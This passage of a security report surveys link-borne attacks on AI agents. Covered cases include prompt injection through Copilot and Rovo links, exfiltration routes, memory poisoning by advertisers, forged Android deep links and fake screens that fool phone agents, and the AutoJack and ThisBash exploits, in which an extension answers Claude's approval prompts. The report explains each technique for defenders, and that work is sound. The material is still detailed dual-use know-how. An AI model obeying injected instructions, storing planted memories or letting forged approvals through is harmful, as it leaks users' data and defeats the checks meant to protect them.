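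Adversa AI argues more persuasively in the survey that security teams commonly don't know these handlers exist, because an app registers its scheme during installation and vendors document the feature poorly. A company can hardly restrict install links if nobody there knows its programmers' computers accept them.

### Is an approved installation a vulnerability?

Cursor had a reasonable case for rejecting CursorJack. The user clicked a link, saw a warning and a preview of the configuration, and approved the installation. Cursor then worked as designed. People can be tricked into installing almost any software, and a vendor that treated every such trick as a flaw in its own product would never run out of flaws to fix. Proofpoint presented its findings as "a risk pattern" that combined install links with deception, and didn't claim to have broken a safeguard.

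Microsoft at first made much the same argument about the 2021 flaw in its Office URL handler, but the argument failed because in some browsers the user hadn't approved anything.

The argument also fails when the dialog is inaccurate. In the two Cursor flaws of 2025, the user approved one thing and Cursor ran another, so the approval can't excuse the result. Cursor accepted both as vulnerabilities and fixed them. GitHub, which issued the CVE number for OpenClaw's flaw, classed it as a user interface that misrepresents critical information. DeepJack is the same kind of flaw. Cursor seems to agree, since it closed the reports as duplicates of known problems rather than as out of scope.

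Severity scores reflect the same disagreement. GitHub rated Cursor's missing-arguments flaw 5.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rated it 9.6, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54133*. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, which may account for part of the gap. But GitHub also rated the flaw as causing a slight loss of confidential information and no damage to the computer's data, as if the only harm were that the dialog omitted some text. In NVD's description of the flaw, an attacker can run any command, which is much closer to NIST's view. MITRE's *Cursor* (2025) gives the later flaw that disguised the installation a score of 8.8.

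The security company Manifold Security found that Cursor's command-line agent could run a command from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted that project. According to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026), Cursor received the report on 20 July 2026 and released a fix three days later. Six days after the fix, it closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact, and it published no advisory.

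Cursor gave two reasons, according to Manifold. An attacker would have to get the user to download or open a malicious project, and the report had not shown a way around Cursor's trust check. Manifold replied that opening other people's projects is what the product is for. It also pointed out that Cursor had issued a CVE with a severity of 8.8 for a very similar flaw in 2025, even though that attack required the same step from the user.

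Manifold has the better argument here. A command that runs before the trust question has avoided the trust check in the only sense that matters to the user, and Cursor's own fix was to move the command behind the question. The case involved no link, but it helps to separate the reports by what the user had agreed to:

| Report | What the user had approved | Cursor's response |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54133 | A command without its arguments | Fixed it and accepted it as a vulnerability |
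| CVE-2025-64106 | What looked like a different tool | Fixed it within two days and accepted it as a vulnerability |
| CursorJack | The installation as shown | Closed the report as out of scope |
| DeepJack | The visible part of a command | Closed the reports as duplicates, with no announced fix |
| Manifold's report | Nothing yet | Fixed it in three days and closed the report as "informative" |

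The most defensible rule is that an approval covers only what the dialog showed. Under that rule, CursorJack is a weakness in the design of install links, and DeepJack is a vulnerability. The label matters because companies use advisories and CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent, and Manifold noted that people still running an old version may not hear of a problem any other way.

### How often people approve

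Cursor's position also assumes that people who click "Install" have made a decision, but evidence from coding agents suggests that many have not. The largest set of figures is from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

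Most of the commands an agent proposes are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran.

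Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was comparing with the testers blocked 937 of the same commands and missed six that testers had caught.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own, on a system where a mistake would not harm them. People guarding their own files may do better, but probably not well enough to make a single dialog a dependable safeguard, because so few testers refused a command that the researchers had chosen to be clearly dangerous.

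Anthropic's figures on plans are more encouraging. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before a large task, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read some dialogs and say no. But a plan is written in ordinary language, and a programmer may reject one just because they prefer another approach. Judging whether a command is malicious is harder and is unrelated to the work the programmer wants to get done.

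An install dialog appears rarely, which should make people pay more attention to it than to the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. But it usually shows a command, and the user has just clicked a link to install something, so the dialog confirms what they expected. The figures for permission prompts are therefore only a rough guide to install links.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking passwords and other secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. But developers who had heard of security incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review, after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The survey recorded awareness and behavior at the same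 time, so it can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives little support to the idea that more warnings about hostile links would solve the problem.

Of the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who review code carefully might therefore still approve the installation of a stranger's MCP server without checking it.

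Users probably keep approving requests more from tiredness and pressure than from trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to meet a deadline. A vendor would therefore be wrong to interpret them as a preference for fewer questions.

Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them. In "Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files", automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, compared with 31 that involved uninformative prompts. In those 80 cases, users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

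*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites older research on warnings, in which repeated privacy notices added up to a substantial burden and "consent fatigue" may have made further prompts less effective. A second dialog after the install dialog would therefore add less protection than it seems to. Users might consider an install prompt opened by a link more carefully if the agent asked them fewer questions during ordinary work.

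### How much install links help an attacker

Adversa AI concedes that install links only modestly improve an attacker's chances. An attacker can already send people to a phishing page, publish a malicious extension or persuade a programmer to paste a command into a terminal, and a link that needs both a click and an approval isn't obviously easier. Proofpoint and Adversa AI both demonstrated their attacks on test systems, and neither describes a real attack that used an install link.

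Attackers have also succeeded with other methods. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's *Security notice* warned of a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace that used the name of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. It affected at most 5,000 users. They didn't need to open a suspicious link, because the extension was in the marketplace where they would normally look for it.

In Adversa AI's view, an install link makes the installation look like a routine action inside a program the user already trusts. Many programmers have learned to be wary of pasting commands, but an install link opens their own editor, which then shows the confirmation dialog in its usual window. This gives an attacker an advantage, though nobody has measured how many more people it would deceive.

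Adversa AI argues mainly from what an attacker would gain. A programmer's computer may contain cloud passwords, active logins and the means to change software that other people use, so one successful installation can affect many people besides the one who approved it. The company describes the risk as unlikely but very high in consequence. That is a fair reason for Cursor to fix a dialog that hides part of a command, particularly as Adversa AI's proposed fix is a multi-line text field.

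## What an agent can do once it accepts the instruction

An agent that accepts a prompt from a link acts with the access its user has already given it, and the link adds none. The same prompt can therefore have trivial effects in one product and very damaging effects in another.

### One request, three agents

Suppose a link asks an agent to summarise what the user worked on this week. Many people would write that request themselves.

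| The agent has | What it would read for the summary | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history only | Earlier conversations and saved facts about the user | Very little outside the chat |
| Email and calendar | Messages, meetings and the names of the people involved | Send or delete messages and change meetings, if the user has allowed it to |
| Files and a terminal | Documents, source code and records of recent commands | Change files, run programs and use stored passwords to reach other systems |

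In all three cases the summary appears on the user's own screen and does no harm. The link becomes dangerous when it also contains an instruction to send the summary to a stranger or to use the same access for something else.

Even the first agent can then reveal private information, because people discuss their health and their employers with chatbots. The flaw in Claude Desktop exposed such conversations on a standard installation. The second agent can also expose other people's messages and password-reset emails for accounts it was never connected to. The third can alter the computer, so the damage may continue after the session ends.

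Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) refers to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A link supplies only the untrusted content. The other two depend on the product and its settings, and exist before the link arrives. The three conditions describe data theft, however, and an agent that can delete files can do harm without communicating with the outside.

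### Reprompt, SearchLeak and RovoBlast

Besides CoSnitch, Varonis published three attacks in 2026 that began with a link containing a prompt, which the assistant submitted automatically. The attacks differed mainly in what the assistant could access.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Microsoft Copilot Personal, for consumers | Enterprise Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for companies | Atlassian's Rovo, for companies |
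| Data within reach | Earlier chats and what Copilot knew about the user | Email, calendar and company files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, and connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 |
| Vendor's fix | 13 January 2026 | By June 2026, on Microsoft's servers | 8 July 2026, on Atlassian's servers |

According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), an attacker could ask Copilot where the user lived, what holidays they had planned or which files they had opened that day. The user did not need to have connected any other service. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data covered only its first web request.

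Once the link's prompt had run, the attacker's server could send Copilot further instructions, choosing each one based on the previous answer. This continued even if the user closed the chat. Inspecting the link would therefore not have revealed what the attacker was going to take. A product that checks only the prompt in a link would also miss such later instructions, so its safeguards need to cover everything the agent does in a session started by a link.

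Microsoft received the Reprompt report in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*, the company said it had released protections and was working on more against similar techniques. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but Varonis soon found a different attack on that product.

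*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that Enterprise Search treated the search text in a link as instructions to Copilot. Enterprise Search does less than Copilot's ordinary chat and mostly finds emails, meetings and documents. That was enough for an attacker, because Copilot searched with all of the user's permissions.

Enterprise Search couldn't contact the attacker's server directly. But the browser started loading an image from Copilot's answer before Microsoft's software had made the answer safe to display, and one of Microsoft's own trusted services then passed the data on. Web developers have known about both types of weakness for years. Cutting an assistant off from the internet therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the browser or another service can still make requests for it.

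The demonstration took only the title of an email, but titles sometimes contain login codes, which The Next Web notes can stay valid for several minutes. Taler also lists salary records and acquisition plans among the possible losses, though these would be at risk only if the person who clicked could open such files.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the click that the attack required. The score is a poor guide to how much a particular company could lose, because that depends on what each employee can read. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use.

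Rovo could reach even more. It works with Jira, which tracks a company's tasks, and Confluence, which holds its internal documents, and it can connect to more than 50 other platforms. Varonis asked Rovo what it could reach. The answer might have been wrong, but the demonstrations confirmed part of it. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data were taken in the demonstrations. In one test, the stolen data was a private API key, which lets a program use another company's service.

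A built-in research tool sent the data out. It could browse the web in several steps without user confirmation, and Varonis encountered few safeguards.

Atlassian fixed the flaw and paid a $6,000 reward, according to The Hacker News (2026). In a statement to SecurityWeek, the company compared the attack to phishing and said it worked only if a user gave Rovo untrusted content. It advised customers to verify that such content came from a trusted source. This advice is difficult to follow for a link like the one in RovoBlast, because it led to Atlassian's own website and would have reassured a careful user who checked the address.

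The Hacker News notes that the attack exposed only data the victim could already access, and did not break Atlassian's permissions. A click by a finance director could therefore expose much more than a click by a new employee. Giving the assistant less access would reduce the loss in either case, and Varonis recommends disconnecting services that a company doesn't need.

Atlassian turns Rovo on by default in its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so many companies may not have decided how much access to allow it. Varonis complains that customers can't fully uninstall it. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira-type apps, its search and chat remain available until they block it for all of those apps.

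Another security company, PromptArmor, found that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could also make Rovo collect internal data and send it out. PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published its findings on 5 August. Three days later, The Hacker News could find no confirmation of a fix. Atlassian had removed one way for a stranger to give Rovo instructions when it repaired the link, but Rovo could still read the same data.

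### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants have a memory, a store of facts and preferences that the software saves from one conversation and gives to the model in later ones. A prompt in a link can include an instruction to save something there, and the effect may last long after the user closes the chat. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the CoSnitch attack on Copilot used memory this way.

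Companies already use such prompts for advertising. In its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, published in February 2026, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that had appeared in email over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts that asked the assistant to remember a company favourably, usually as a trusted source. Most also asked for the summary the button offered. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

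These were legitimate businesses, and one of them sold security products. With the most aggressive prompts, they tried to save whole passages of advertising, including lists of product features. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website. The tools' makers promote them as a way to get assistants to cite the site more often.

Search Engine Land describes the buttons as shortcuts for readers that can't retrain a model or change Google's rankings. Each button can affect only the assistant of the person who uses it. But someone who asks for a summary of an article about a medicine has not agreed to let the publisher influence later answers about their health. Microsoft also worries that an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments on its pages the same way.

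The study counted prompts but did not measure their effects. Microsoft writes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, but it doesn't report how often an assistant stored the instruction or whether a stored instruction changed a later answer. In an illustration with a fictional website, the assistant's memory listed the site as a trusted source, so at least one assistant could store the instruction.

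The study also doesn't include the number of people who clicked. It would have missed buttons that appeared on web pages but never in emails, so the true number of companies is probably higher than 31. Microsoft's conclusion that the technique is "already widespread" is plausible, given the free tools, but these figures don't establish it.

### How often a planted memory works

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the buttons' effects. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests in which researchers planted false memories through documents instead of links.

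Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divided the process into three steps. The assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and let it affect the answer. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

The researchers tested six models from early 2026 with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, they stored from 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false preferences and beliefs. The next two steps depended heavily on the subject of the later conversation.

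| | Later conversation on a related subject | Later conversation on an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Memory affected the answer, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| All three steps succeeded | 41–74% | 0–1% |

Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.5 gives a success rate of about one half when the question is on a related subject. A planted preference for one cloud provider would therefore hardly ever affect answers about recipes, but it would often affect answers about cloud providers, which would be enough for an advertiser.

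These rates may overstate how often ordinary advertising would succeed, because the researchers used another model to search for text that worked well. A simpler method hid the false memory in an invented user review. It succeeded in 4.2% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79% of these memories.

Unlike a planted document, however, a link's prompt arrives as if the user had written it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested extra instructions that told models not to form memories from outside content. These helped some models a great deal, and the models still readily saved whatever a user directly asked them to remember. A "remember this company" prompt from a button looks like such a request, so this defence probably wouldn't stop it.

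Planted rules can also change what an agent does. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested agents that had kept an attacker's rule in memory. In about 56% of the eligible cases, the agent followed the rule in a later session, still completed the user's task and did nothing that the evaluation judged abnormal, so a user would have had little reason to check its memory. Agents followed the rules less often, but still sometimes, when there were signs that a rule belonged to a different situation.

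In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described how Microsoft 365 Copilot now checks content for malicious instructions before saving it to memory and records each memory update in the customer's audit log. Microsoft gave no figures for how well the checks work, but the log could help supply what the February study lacked. Microsoft's security tools can already list the employees who clicked a suspicious assistant link. A company could compare that list with the log to see how many clicks led to a saved memory, though it would still have to test whether the memory changed any answers.

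### What attackers have done so far

Reprompt, SearchLeak and RovoBlast were researchers' demonstrations. No known public report describes criminals using a link with a prompt to attack someone's assistant. The only documented case of outsiders using such links on real people at any scale is in Microsoft's February study, where companies used them to attract customers rather than to steal passwords.

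Criminals have also tried to mislead assistants through email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. If the instructions worked, the assistant would present the email as genuine or urgent, which would make the phishing more convincing, but the victim still had to open the attachment. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was.

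Such attacks are hard to count because a detector can also match emails that don't target AI. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for emails that hide instructions to AI systems in invisible characters. On 9 February 2026, the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The researchers read a sample and found no instructions to an assistant. The jump came from ordinary phishers, who had put the characters inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters.

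Criminals don't seem to have written most of the hidden instructions on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with data from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed about 15,300 cases. In the main web collection, site operators had placed 80.6% of them. Many were meant to detect AI bots or keep them from using the site's content, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation.

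In the researchers' tests, models followed such instructions at most 8% of the time. But the search relied on known attack phrases, so it would tend to miss a polite request to remember a company. It also covered the text of pages and server responses, not prompts inside links.

The lack of reported crime is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. An assistant that searches a mailbox on an attacker's behalf uses the user's own account, and Varonis notes that little distinguishes this from normal use. The links also lead to genuine Microsoft or Atlassian addresses, which security filters tend to trust. Microsoft's statement about SearchLeak carries some weight because vendors have the best records. For Rovo, The Hacker News found no such assurance, only two research reports that mention no real victims.

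Criminals may also have had few opportunities. Microsoft and Atlassian fixed SearchLeak and RovoBlast before Varonis published the details, so criminals would have had to find the flaws themselves to use them. Advertisers don't need flaws like these, because they can get an assistant to remember a company with a button that uses a link that accepts a prompt.

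## When software rather than a person opens the link

Most of the attacks so far needed a person to click something, and platforms treat that user gesture as a sign that the person wanted the result. An AI agent can now make that click. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company's browser agent can click links and fill out forms without asking the user to approve each action. Instead, a safety classifier checks whether actions are safe and match the user's request. An agent like this may open a link its user never saw, and some agents can also answer the dialog that follows.

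### What a click is worth

Some software clicks are easy to recognise because browsers record whether a script on the page created each click, but the program that responds to the click has to check that record. Anthropic's browser agent, then a beta product called Claude for Chrome, did not check it. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that any other browser extension able to run scripts on claude.ai could fake a click and start one of nine preset tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

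By default, the agent asked for approval before it read anything, but if the user had allowed it to act without asking, the task ran at once. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 when the agent could act without approval. Anthropic acknowledged the report in May, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July.

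Anthropic had introduced the preset tasks to fix an earlier flaw that let extensions send the agent any text. As Malwarebytes notes in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the fix limited the requests an extension could make without restricting which extensions could make them.

Checking the label would stop clicks faked by a script, but not clicks by an agent that controls the mouse or touchscreen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Assistants to Adversaries* that the agents phone manufacturers build into their devices often create touches through the operating system's own input functions. These touches closely resemble a real person's, so an app that waits for a tap will accept them.

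Suppose a hostile page gets an agent to click a link to an installed app. The click satisfies the browser's user-gesture requirement. The browser then shows a prompt to confirm opening the app, and the app may show its own before going ahead. A person could notice something wrong at either prompt. If the agent answers both, the prompts add little protection because the page has already misled the model that answers them.

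An agent that works only inside web pages may be unable to press a button in the browser's own dialog, but one that operates the whole desktop could. According to Anthropic's help page for Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from another device, Claude can use the apps on the user's computer.

Anthropic's comparison of its automated check with human testers suggests that an agent may be a better judge than a tired person. But the agent's click reflects the software's judgement, so it isn't evidence that the user wanted to open the link.

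### Why phone agents use deep links

Many phone agents work by looking at a screenshot, choosing a tap or swipe, and then looking at a new screenshot. Reaching a page several menus deep can take many steps, and the agent can make a mistake at each one. A deep link can replace most of these steps. *From Tapping to Hopping* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight search, where one link containing the cities and dates opens the list of results.

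They built an agent, GUI-Hopper, that combines links with taps:

1. Software extracted possible links from 26 commercial Android apps and tried them on real phones. It kept 1,251 that opened a useful screen, and recorded what each screen showed. Of these links, 246 accepted details such as an address.
2. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on tasks that mixed links and taps. In some examples they withheld the useful link or made the agent open a wrong one, so that it would learn to recover. Further training rewarded the agent for completing tasks, with small bonuses for using links correctly and taking fewer steps.
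3. During a task, the software offers the agent up to ten likely links. After the agent opens one, the software checks whether the expected screen appeared. If not, the agent carries on by tapping.

The researchers compared GUI-Hopper with the same models trained to use only taps and similar screen actions. They ran 117 tasks three times each on a simulated phone, and 119 tasks on real phones.

| Model size (parameters) | Simulated phone, taps only | Simulated phone, with links | Real phones, taps only | Real phones, with links |
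|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 52.7% | 60.1% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| 9 billion | 54.4% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 86.6% |
| 35 billion | 57.8% | 64.1% | 79.2% | 89.1% |

The agents with links also took 15–23% fewer steps. Some of the improvement came from the training rather than the links. On the simulated phone, the largest GUI-Hopper model still completed 61.8% of tasks without links, although the smallest completed only 53.0%. The researchers did not run this comparison on real phones.

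The strongest general models don't need links to do well. On the real phones, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.9% of the tasks without them and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96.6%. Too many links can lower the performance of a model that hasn't learned to use them. On the simulated phone, Qwen3.7-Plus's score fell from 61.5% to 53.0% when it received the full catalogue. Links are therefore most useful for making smaller, cheaper agents faster and more reliable. The study covers only Android, and an agent can open only the screens that apps make available to outside callers.

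According to GUI-Hopper's instructions to the model, a link only opens a screen or fills in a form, and never sends, saves or posts anything. However, the sample links in the same instructions include one that sets an alarm and another that starts a timer. These actions are harmless, but an agent that relies on this rule could be wrong about a link with more serious effects.

### Forged links and forged apps

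When an agent opens a deep link, it becomes the caller, and the link may reach the wrong app. Wu and colleagues tested nine Android agents, five of them research frameworks and four of them commercial assistants, whose names they withheld. In each test, the phone already had a malicious app on it.

For the forged links, the malicious app registered the same link patterns as Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, and Amap, a navigation app. When the agent searched for food or planned a route, it could collect the search terms or the route's start and end addresses. In a separate test, the researchers replaced WeChat, Google Maps and the phone's clock with fakes that had the same package names, the identifiers Android uses for apps. They also tried fakes that copied only a real app's icon and visible name.

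| Attack | Four commercial assistants | Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent | AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged deep link | Worked on all four | Failed | Not applicable |
| Forged package name | Worked on all four | Failed | Not applicable |
| Copied icon and name | Failed | 10 of 10 attempts on each | Not applicable |
| Pop-up just before a tap | 10 of 10 on two, failed on two | 10 of 10 on each | 10 of 10 on each |

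The commercial assistants opened apps through deep links or package names, so copied icons did not affect them. The three frameworks in the middle column found apps by looking at the screen, so they tapped the fake icons. Neither method confirmed that the right app had opened.

The pop-up attack is another reason not to treat a tap as a sign of intent. The pop-up appeared after the agent had decided where to tap but before it tapped, so the agent pressed something that neither it nor its user had chosen.

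The forged-link attack relied on custom schemes, which any app can claim. Verified links would have prevented it if Meituan and Amap had offered them for those screens and the assistants had used them. The assistants launched the fakes with copied package names directly by name, so there was no link to verify. To reject those fakes, the assistants would have needed to check the developer's signing certificate themselves, as Android does when it verifies a link. Verified links also don't protect against pop-ups, or against copied icons when the agent opens apps by tapping.

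An agent can also specify which app should receive a custom-scheme link. Sun and colleagues do this in their published example for Amap, so another app with the same scheme would not receive the link, although a fake that had replaced Amap under the same package name would. GUI-Hopper's check of the opened screen might expose some impostors, but only after they had received the link's contents. The researchers designed these features for reliability and did not test them against attackers.

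Wu and colleagues tested only two link patterns and three package names, and they reported whether these attacks succeeded but not how many times they tried them. All five frameworks used the same model, GPT-4o, and the products have probably changed since 2025. The researchers write in their introduction that pop-ups and invisible overlays defeated every agent, but their table shows that each worked on seven of the nine. Two phone makers acknowledged the researchers' reports.

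### Attacks on what the agent sees

An attacker who can change what an agent sees does not need to forge a link. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. These agents run on a computer and control an Android phone through a connection meant for software developers. The attacks again required a malicious app on the phone, and the researchers ran each one 20 times per agent.

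Three attacks changed the picture on the screen, and all three worked on every agent. Two hid text from people by making it very faint or placing it in the screen's rounded corners. The third displayed a fake WeChat login page, and each agent entered the user's password in all 20 trials.

The other four attacks targeted the connections between the agent, the phone and the computer:

- Altering the agent's screenshots worked on four agents, in 19 or 20 of 20 trials.
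- Intercepting text on its way to the phone worked on three agents, in every trial.
- Reading text as the agent entered it worked on all five, in every trial.
- Running a command on the agent's computer worked on four, in every trial.

These counts measure different kinds of harm. In the hidden-text tests, an attack counted as successful if the model could read the text, even if it did not obey it. Six models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials, but the phrase contained no instruction. The results for commands and stolen passwords are stronger evidence because the harmful action took place. The researchers describe their study as a feasibility test. People who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk.

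The projects offered no private channel for reporting security flaws, and the paper reports no fixes, so some of the agents may still be vulnerable. Verified links would not have stopped any of the seven attacks, because none of them used a link.

A confirmation dialog may not help either. Many agents request confirmation only when the model classifies an action as sensitive, and a false screen can make a payment look routine. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing this decision on the action itself. Every payment would then require confirmation, whatever the screen showed.

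### AutoJack

Agents on desktop computers often rely on local services, programs that accept connections from other software on the same machine. Microsoft (2026) found that a web page could reach such a service in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building and testing agents with the company's AutoGen framework. In this attack, which Microsoft named AutoJack, a hostile page could run a program on a developer's computer once the agent's browser opened it, for example because the developer had asked the agent to summarise the page.

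Three mistakes made this possible:

- The service accepted connections only from the same computer. According to Microsoft, this kept out a hostile page in a person's browser, but not one in a browser that a local agent was running.
- AutoGen Studio's login check skipped this service because the developers expected the service to do its own check. It had none.
- The service started any program named in the request, on the assumption that it was an MCP server.

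The outcome resembled that of a malicious install link, but without the install dialog. The page's own code contacted the service, so the language model didn't have to follow any instructions on the page.

Microsoft's security team reported the flaw to AutoGen Studio's maintainers, who fixed it before it reached a published package. It therefore affected only developers who had built a recent version from the source code. The service now requires a login and no longer takes the program's details from the address used to connect.

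Checking where a connection comes from would have protected Zoom's local web server from hostile pages in 2019, but the check is less useful when an agent on the trusted computer opens strangers' pages. Microsoft advises developers to require a login even for local services and to list the programs allowed to run as MCP servers.

### ThisBash

Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. The security company Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the site displayed no link to it. A browser extension that could control pages on claude.ai could therefore command Claude Desktop as if it were the user. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes a test in which commands sent this way led Claude to install a software package, which then opened the Calculator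 app. An attacker could have used the same access to steal files.

Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar package, so the researchers sent a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. Claude also showed approval prompts, but their buttons were on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension pressed them and no person had to click anything.

The attack required Dispatch to be on, the computer to be awake and the user to be signed in to both the website and the app. It also required a malicious or compromised extension, which can already do serious harm by reading private pages and acting through the user's accounts. ThisBash extended that harm from the browser to the whole computer.

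| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Forever Security reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 19 May | Anthropic accepts it as valid, but closes the report as a duplicate of an issue it had found itself |
| 13 October | Anthropic tells the researchers that it plans to retire Dispatch, with the end of October as the target |
| 4 November | Forever Security publishes its findings and describes the flaw as still exploitable |

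This timeline relies on the researchers' account of Anthropic's replies. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) found on 6 November that the Dispatch help page did not mention a retirement, but did say that Dispatch was closed to new users and that some existing users could keep it "for now". Anyone who still has Dispatch should assume the flaw remains. The researchers recommend turning off Dispatch's cross-device access if it isn't needed, and reviewing which browser extensions have access to claude.ai.

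Forever Security ran the test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. It believes an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but it has not demonstrated this and reports no real attacks. The company also says that two other Claude features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but it has not published a test of either.

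Weizman mainly argues that a signed-in web session does not prove that the user authorised a command on their computer. The test supports this because the website's login was genuine throughout.

### Telling a person's request from a program's

An operating system could often tell a person's touch from a simulated one, because agents simulate touches through functions the system provides. But blocking simulated touches would also block agents that people want to use. The system would instead need to determine which program made a request, whether the request is part of a task the user gave, and whether any approval came from a source the program could not control.

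Identifying the program that opened a link is easier than determining whether the user wanted it opened. Microsoft recommends running a browsing agent under a different identity from the developer's, such as a separate user account or a virtual machine. It also sells a service, Entra Agent ID, that gives agents their own identities in a company's systems. On recent versions of Android, an agent could share its identity with the app it opens, so the app would know that an agent had opened the link and could treat it more cautiously.

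Approval prompts need to appear where other software can't imitate them or press their buttons. In ThisBash, the extension could reach the buttons on the website but couldn't have reached a dialog in Claude Desktop itself. Such a dialog would be inconvenient for someone using Dispatch away from the computer, though a phone app could show it instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures for parts of the screen, or a protected part of the device for important dialogs, so that an agent could recognise a genuine dialog. They also want agents to learn the phone's state from system functions that other apps can't fake, but they say such functions don't exist yet.

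Agent developers can make some improvements without waiting for the platforms. Wu and colleagues changed Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it checked the screen again before acting and compared each action more closely with the user's instructions. Before the change, attacks using pop-ups, copied icons and misleading on-screen text had worked in all 10 attempts. After it, pop-ups and copied icons no longer worked, and misleading text worked in two of 10 attempts.

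Deciding whether an action belongs to the user's task is harder because it requires judgement. Anthropic tries to do this in its browser agent with a classifier. Such a check is useful only if the software can identify which request came from the user. In ThisBash, the extension supplied the request, the reassurance and the approval, so the installation would have matched what the user appeared to have asked for.

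## Limiting what a link can make an agent do

An app that can't tell who wrote a link can still restrict what the link does. It can require proof that its own user made the link, accept only certain actions, give the agent less access, or stop the agent before a risky step. Some of these controls depend on the model recognising an attack, while others are ordinary software that works the same way regardless of the model's output.

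### Links that contain a key

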